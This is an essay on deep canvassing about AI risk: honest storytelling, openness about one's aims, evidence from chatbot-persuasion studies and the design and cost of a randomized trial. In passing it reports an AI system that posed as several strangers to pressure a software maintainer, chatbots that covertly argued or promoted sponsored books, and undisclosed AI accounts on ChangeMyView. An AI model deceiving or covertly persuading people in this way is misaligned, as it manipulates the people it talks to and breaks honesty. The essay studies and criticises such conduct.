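So the truth had an advantage because the system was told to be accurate, and a storyteller can follow the same rule. The system could still mislead people by selecting true facts that supported a false conclusion, as a canvasser does by collecting only the most alarming incidents. Alexander later worried, in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), that reasoned debate may sometimes favour the wrong side.

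Listening can be dishonest too. Elena asks for Tom's view as if she were curious about it, but she has come to change it. If nothing he could say would affect her, her interest is partly an act. Alexander thinks a debate is productive only if both people want to be there and accept that the other might convince them. Tom didn't ask for a visit, and many canvassers have never considered that he might be right. Pretending to be curious does little to help them persuade him, since good listening seems to add nothing to the persuasive effect of telling a story.

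### What can be said for stories

A story can include evidence. In *Fact versus Fiction*, Krause-Galoni and Rucker compared advertisements that scattered arguments through a story with others that grouped them together. Grouping made people think harder about the arguments without making them less absorbed in the story. Product claims are much easier to judge than forecasts, but a canvasser could still try telling what happened and then giving the facts together, so the listener can question them.

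Defensiveness also distorts judgment. Someone who dismisses AI risk because his party's leader dismissed it isn't weighing the evidence, and a story that lets him consider the subject without feeling disloyal may improve his thinking. This is a good reply for people like him, but canvassers shouldn't assume that most doubters are. Many people came to doubt that facts persuade because of the "backfire effect", in which a correction supposedly strengthens the false belief. According to Slate Star Codex, two teams with opposite findings ran a larger study together and found that corrections generally don't backfire. In *Just the Facts*, evidence also produced an average shift of 8.0 points among people who considered their conspiracy theory very important to their worldview.

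People who say their own reasons aloud can also examine them. Once Tom has said that a company shouldn't check its own work, he can defend that reason or give it up. But saying it aloud may also harden his view, and Elena's questions influence which reasons he mentions. When she asks why he didn't choose 0, he looks for a reason to worry. If she also asked what would lower his number, he would have a fairer chance to examine his view.

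### Two stories about AI

These arguments lead to different conclusions for different stories. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes the incident with the software maintainer that Elena mentioned to Tom. Elena could tell it from the maintainer's side: "You look after a piece of free software. A stranger sends you a change, and then other strangers press you to accept it. They're all the same machine." She shouldn't add what the maintainer felt unless she knows.

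The objection is weak against this story because Tom can ask whether it really happened, whether the safeguards were on and how often models do such things, and each answer should change how much weight he gives it. AISI itself cautions that examples like this one don't show how effective AI would be at influencing people.

Now suppose Elena says, "Imagine the phones go dead while you're at work. You can't reach your daughter, and nobody can switch the machines off." Tom can't check any of it. If he answers that he would do anything to protect her, his reason is sincere and his own, but it has no bearing on what AI will do. None of the replies makes this story a reason to think a catastrophe is likely.

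The difference between the stories is how much each should change Tom's estimate:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of having this story to tell if the claim is true ÷ chance of having it if the claim is false)

Anyone could make up the scene with the phones whether AI was dangerous or safe, so the ratio is 1 and Tom's estimate shouldn't move. The incident is strong evidence that an AI system can try to deceive people to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio for the second claim is 1.5. If Tom started at 5%, he should end at about 7%. If he ends at 40%, his odds have grown nearly 13-fold, and most of that growth came from something other than the evidence.

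Elena's account of sitting in her car outside her mother's house includes both evidence, which is what she had read, and her reaction to it, which shows Tom that she is serious. She can honestly let him see that she was frightened, since fear is a reasonable response to a real danger, but it would be dishonest to offer her fear as proof that the danger is real.

### What it costs to be open

The largest recent comparison of covert and open persuasion does not support hiding the aim to persuade, though canvassers may fear that people will resist if they know about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of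 these groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This shows that a persuader can be open and still have a large effect. It doesn't show that openness makes an argument stronger, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and may have argued very little.

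Two other experiments better isolate the effect of openness on persuasion, because the chatbot had the same instructions regardless of what people knew about its aim. In *Just the Facts*, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points among people who knew the AI would try to change their minds, compared with 10.9 among those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with openness reducing the effect by about half.

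In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points when people saw no notice, and by 13.1 when a label identified it as an AI. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions, the effect fell by about half, to 6.3 points.

One of those instructions was to conceal the aim, so people in the last group also learned that the chatbot was supposed to deceive them. A canvasser who says why she has come isn't hiding her aim, so her openness may reduce persuasion less. People in the last group also reported arguing back more. Anyone who accepts the objection to stories should welcome that, because the remaining 6.3-point effect persisted despite more criticism than the original 12.6-point effect faced.

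Covert persuasion sometimes works. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro had 2,012 people choose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Promotion had nearly three times as much effect through a chatbot as through an ordinary search engine. So the case for openness can't rest on the claim that secrecy always fails. Secrecy also carries a risk. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that an ethical backlash ended an experiment in which researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to debate people on the forum ChangeMyView.

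All of this evidence comes from chatbots, and people may respond differently to a human. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports experiments in which an AI wrote every reply but some participants thought a human had. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. A human who announces an aim may therefore meet more resistance than a chatbot does. The evidence is mixed, though. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which belief change was about as large when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

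The chatbot studies also can't show how many people would refuse to talk. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, whereas a voter can shut the door on a canvasser. But the canvassers in the immigration trial were open about what they wanted and had a lasting effect. Nobody has compared them with canvassers who hid their aim, but the method evidently doesn't depend on hiding it.

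### What canvassing does to the canvasser

In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman surveyed canvassers before and after three campaigns. Two were about immigration and had 23 canvassers each. The third was for Joe Biden in 2020 and had 104. Nearly all the canvassers were liberals, and many of the voters they spoke to leaned Republican. The canvassers' average rating of Trump voters rose by 4.5 points from 17.9 out of 100, and their rating of Republican voters rose by 3.8 points from 30.6.

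The researchers calculate that this would reverse more than a decade's growth in hostility between the parties' supporters. There was no control group, so something else could have caused the change. But it appeared in three campaigns at different times, and elections normally make such hostility worse. The canvassers probably changed because they heard stories too. Voters told a story in 74% of the conversations, and about a quarter of the canvassers in the Biden campaign wrote afterwards about an emotional connection that made the other side seem more human. About 7% described mainly bad experiences.

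The study measured how canvassers felt about voters, and a canvasser can come to like Trump voters without agreeing with them about immigration. On AI risk, canvassers may even become surer of their own view, though nobody seems to have measured this. If people persuade themselves by saying their reasons aloud, a volunteer who explains five times in an evening how she came to fear AI may strengthen her own belief.

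Persuaders should expect to change their minds about some things, though. Few voters will know anything that should change Elena's estimate of the risk, but many will see problems with her policy, as Tom did when he brought up China. If a whole season of these conversations doesn't change what she asks for at all, she probably hasn't been listening. To test her estimate of the risk, she would do better to talk with a well-informed sceptic.

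### Rules for a speaker

1. Say at the start what you want and why you came. This may cost you some agreement, but mostly from people who would have objected if they had known.
2. Before you tell a story, ask whether you could tell it just as well if AI were safe. If so, use it to explain how you feel, and don't use it to make a catastrophe sound more likely.
3. Keep the facts in a story together and stop after them, so that the other person has a chance to object.
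4. Mention the best fact on the other side without waiting for someone to ask, because a selection of true facts can mislead as well as a lie.
5. Decide before you go out what a voter could say that would change your view or your policy, and tell the other canvassers afterwards if you heard it.
6. If someone ends up more frightened than your evidence justifies, tell them so, even though it will lower the number they give you.

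## Testing whether the conversations changed anything

The number Tom gives Elena at the end of the visit is poor evidence that he has changed his mind, even if she behaves honestly. To find out whether he has, someone with no visible connection to her has to ask him again weeks later and compare his answer with those of people who had a different conversation. A trial on AI risk would have to reach about 4,200 people to detect an effect of the expected size, and it might cost $260,000. A local group could run a much smaller trial, but it would probably miss the effect unless it was surprisingly large.

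### Why the second rating misleads

Tom might give a higher second rating just to be polite, since adding a point is easy and lets the visit end well. Even a questioner on a screen seems to affect answers. Endres, Hillygus and colleagues had people fill in an online questionnaire and also interviewed them, either by video or in person. On several measures, including the tendency to give answers that look good, the video interviews were more like the in-person ones than like the questionnaire.

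In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that demand effects probably have a limited impact and that good design normally deals with them. *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which reports tests on more than 12,000 people, argues that online experiments are fairly safe from them. But a canvasser who asks for a new number on the doorstep has none of the protection of good design.

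The rating also has no comparison group. Some people will change their number just because someone asked them twice, and only those who stay to the end give a second one. Clean50's *Building Durable Climate Support Through Conversation* describes nearly 3,000 conversations in Alberta, each with a short assessment before and after, but a larger sample doesn't correct for these problems or for people answering out of politeness.

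Such figures can also become exaggerated when others repeat them. Neighbours United reported moving one in three people in Trail, but Tamarack Institute's *from apathy to action* describes them as one in three residents and says they changed their "beliefs and behaviours", although the canvassers' ratings measured only opinions.

The best reason for caution comes from the Leadership LAB, which developed deep canvassing. In 2015, its volunteers canvassed voters in Los Angeles County about abortion. They showed voters a video of a woman describing her abortion, exchanged personal stories with them, and asked for a final rating. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, had randomly assigned 1,982 people to this conversation or one about recycling, and the volunteers reached 699 of them. Although the canvassers were experienced and using their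 own method, the average effect across surveys one week and five weeks later was effectively zero (−0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.03). Fleischer and colleagues warned the next year that encouraging anecdotes can make a programme seem to work when it doesn't, and advised groups to have their programmes measured independently.

### Four conversations to compare

A trial for AI risk could randomly assign households to four conversations.

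| Group | What the canvasser does |
|---|---|
| Story with listening | Asks for the person's view, listens without judging, tells how they came to worry about AI, then gives three facts |
| Information with listening | Asks and listens in the same way, then explains the same three facts without a story |
| Information alone | Explains the three facts without drawing out the person's view |
| Placebo | Talks for a minute about something unrelated, such as library opening hours |

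Comparing the two groups with listening would show what a story adds to the facts. Comparing the two groups without a story would show what listening adds. The placebo group would show whether any of the conversations works. The design has no group with a story but no listening. When Santoro and colleagues tested conversations about immigration, a story worked just as well without listening as with it. That may not hold for AI, so researchers with money for a fifth group should add this one.

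The same canvassers should hold all four kinds of conversation. They also need to confirm who answered the door, and record that person as reached, before the scripts diverge. Otherwise the placebo group might include people who would have refused to talk about AI, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

A university should run the surveys under its own name, with dozens of questions and only a few about AI. A World Bank blog post lists separating the survey from the programme, in time and in who conducts it, among the standard precautions. The first survey comes before any visit. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that asking people about a subject beforehand makes results more precise without changing them, although researchers have worried that it changes how people respond later. Their evidence comes from survey experiments,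 however, and people who have just answered questions about AI might still pay more attention when a canvasser brings it up on the doorstep.

Follow-up surveys would go out after one week, one month and five months. Halfway through the one-month survey, everyone, including the placebo group, would watch a one-minute advertisement arguing that a slowdown would give China the lead and delay new medicines. Voters will hear the case about China, so an effect that vanishes after the advertisement would be of little use to a campaign. Kalla and Broockman did something similar in their later trials about transgender people, and said in advance that they would analyse the questions before and after the advertisement separately.

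Dropout can bias even a randomized trial. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) studied 56,000 Wisconsin voters in the 2008 election and found that canvassing made infrequent voters less likely to answer the survey afterwards. If a conversation about AI annoys sceptics and they stop answering, the remaining group will look persuaded even if nobody changed their mind. Researchers can check for this by using the first survey to see whether the people who stayed in each group started out with similar views.

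### What to ask

The trial should measure probability, worry, policy support and action separately.

| Outcome | Sample question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | "How likely is it that, before 2100, AI systems that people cannot control will kill most of humanity?" | Eight ranges, from "less than 1 in 1,000" to "more than 1 in 2" |
| Worry | "In the past seven days, on how many days did you worry about AI systems escaping human control?" | 0 to 7 |
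| Policy support | "Should the law stop companies from building more powerful AI until independent testers show that people can control it, even if this delays new medicines?" | Five options, from "definitely not" to "definitely" |
| Action | "Would you like to send your member of Congress a message about this law, for or against it?" | Whether a message goes out, and on which side |

The probability question needs several answer ranges below 5%, because many people who doubt the risk start there. It also covers only one outcome, so a separate question would cover a permanent loss of control in which most people survive. The policy question mentions something people would have to give up for a pause, because support drops when there is a tradeoff.

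Vague survey questions can make opinions appear to change when they haven't. Suppose a survey asks, "Are you concerned about losing control of AI?" Before Elena's visit, Tom might say no because the phrase means little to him. During the visit, she uses it several times, and he connects it with his complaint that AI companies check their own work. A week later he says yes. He has learned a name for an opinion he already held, and he still doesn't think machines could take over.

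Randomization doesn't solve this, because only the canvassed groups heard the phrase. If 10 in every 100 canvassed people did what Tom did, the trial would show a gain of 10 points even though nobody had changed their mind about the danger. The Miami researchers suspected the opposite problem, that an unfamiliar word had hidden a real effect. One safeguard is to ask people to describe in a sentence or two how AI could cause a disaster. Someone who doesn't know which group each person was in can then count how many describe a system acting against people's wishes.

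Comparing three conversations with the placebo on four outcomes in three follow-up surveys gives 36 results. Even if nothing worked, about two would pass the usual 5% test by luck. The researchers should therefore announce beforehand which result matters most. A sensible choice is the effect of the story with listening on policy support after five months.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group is:

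people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) ÷ d²

Here, d is the effect size the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. R² is the share of the variation in people's later answers that their first answers predict.

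The effect in the immigration trial was d = 0.08. For an effect of that size and no first survey, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0064 = 2,450 people per group. If answers to a first survey explain three-quarters of the variation in later answers, the study needs only a quarter as many people, or about 610 per group. Most of the difference between Tom's 3 and a neighbour's 9 existed before any canvasser arrived. A first survey lets researchers subtract that earlier difference, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

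| Effect to detect (d) | No first survey | One question (R² = 0.25) | Several questions (R² = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 610 | 460 | 150 |
| 0.08 | 2,450 | 1,840 | 610 |
| 0.04 | 9,800 | 7,350 | 2,450 |

Combining the answers to several questions about each attitude helps so much because people answer any single question a little inconsistently. In the abortion study, Broockman and colleagues give an R² of 0.25 for a typical single question and 0.81 for the combined answers. Using the answers from the first survey in that study cut the standard error from 0.08 to 0.03. Combining four questions about vaccination gave an R² of 0.75. Opinions about AI catastrophe may be less stable than opinions about abortion or vaccines, so it would be wise to survey a couple of hundred people twice before settling on a number. A first survey helps much less with questions about a one-off action, such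 as writing to Congress. If 3% of the placebo group sent a supportive message, detecting a rise to 5% would take about 1,500 people per group.

The bottom row of the table matters most for comparing the conversations with each other. If a story adds only 0.04 to the effect of information, 610 people per group won't be enough to detect the difference. A trial of that size can show whether each conversation beats the placebo, but it could easily fail to show which is best.

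The 610 are people who answer the last survey, so the trial has to start with many more. The effect of 0.08 already includes people who break off the conversation, which leaves unanswered doors, dropout and ignored invitations to add. With roughly the response rates of the immigration trial, four groups would need:

| Stage | Share who continue | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive an invitation to the first survey | 3.6% answer it | 390,000 |
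| Answer the first survey | 30% come to the door | 14,000 |
| Come to the door | 58% answer the last survey | 4,200 |
| Answer the last survey | – | 2,440 |

Broockman and colleagues paid 35 cents a letter and $5 for each completed follow-up survey. At those rates, the letters would cost about $137,000 and the three follow-ups about $39,000. If a canvasser's shift costs $140, including training and travel, and reaches seven people, canvassing would cost $20 per person reached, or another $84,000. The total is about $260,000, excluding the cost of writing the script and analysing the results.

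That is a lot of money, but the usual methods would cost far more. Without a placebo, researchers have to survey everyone, including the people canvassers never reached. With 30% at home, an effect of 0.08 shrinks to 0.024 across the whole list, and detecting it takes 11 times as many completed surveys. Broockman and colleagues calculated that a doorstep study costing over $1,000,000 with common methods could cost about $20,000 with a placebo, a first survey, combined questions and online answers. (Their example would reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 or more.)

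### What a changed mind costs

The cost of each additional supporter of a policy is:

cost per changed mind = cost per person reached ÷ increase in the share who support the policy

If a campaign spends $20 per person and support rises by 2.2 percentage points, as it did in the immigration trial, gaining one additional supporter costs about $910. This figure is sensitive to the assumed effect.

| Assumption | Lasting increase | Cost per additional supporter |
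|---|---|---|
| Same effect as on immigration | 2.2 points | $910 |
| Half the effect | 1.1 points | $1,820 |
| Same effect, but only 40% of it lasts | 0.88 points | $2,270 |
| Half the effect, and only 40% of it lasts | 0.44 points | $4,550 |

Even the first row is uncertain, because the immigration data are consistent with a rise of anywhere from about zero to 4.5 points. The true cost could therefore be $450 or any higher amount. Preparing the script would add to the cost. If a programme spent $60,000 on preparation and reached 3,000 people, every figure in the table would double.

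Advocates can easily choose an assumption that makes their method look better. Fleischer and colleagues compare a mailing with a deep canvass. The mailing costs $2 per voter and raises turnout by half a point, or $400 per vote. The canvass costs $10 per contact and has an assumed effect of 5 points, or $200 per vote. If the effect were 2.2 points, the canvass would cost $455 per vote, more than the mailing.

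People's Action (2020) reported a 3.1-point effect on the margin between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. A voter who switches from Trump to Biden changes the margin by two, so 100 completed calls may have led as few as one or two people to change sides. That is a net figure, since some people may have moved the other way.

### A version for a local group

A group that can reach about 400 people, close to the minimum number of conversations Fleischer and colleagues recommend for an experiment, should drop the two information groups and compare the full conversation with a placebo. It should still randomize by household, ask several questions about one policy beforehand, and have someone else, perhaps a local college, send the surveys. A single follow-up survey after a month is more useful than one on the same evening.

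If three-quarters of the 400 answer, that leaves 150 in each group. With an R² of 0.75, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16, as large as the one in Miami. It has only about a 28% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, so organizers whose conversations work as well as those on immigration would probably miss the effect and might wrongly give up. If they did detect it, they would overestimate it by at least about 40%, because an estimate has to be above about 0.11 to be statistically significant.

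The small trial can still rule out the huge effects that doorstep ratings suggest. It would also show how many people finish the conversation, how many answer the survey, and whether they understood what the canvasser was saying. Finding people to survey is the main expense. At the response rates above, reaching 400 people takes about 37,000 letters, or $13,000 in postage. Skipping the first survey would save most of that, but the smallest effect the group could reliably detect would then be about 0.32, twice the Miami result.

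Some groups won't be willing to give half their contacts a placebo. People's Action tried to call everyone who had answered two earlier surveys and completed 695 conversations. Broockman and Kalla analysed the results with a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change among people who had the conversation with the change among those who didn't. The weakness is that people who pick up the phone may have been changing their minds anyway, though two earlier surveys make it possible to check whether the groups were already diverging. The final survey came only six days after the call on average. People's Action also highlighted an effect of 8.5 points among independent women, who can have been only a small part of the 695. A local group should avoid dividing its few hundred people this way.

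Groups would do better to run the study together. Four groups using the same script, questions and method of random assignment would have a combined 600 people per condition, nearly enough to detect an effect of 0.08.
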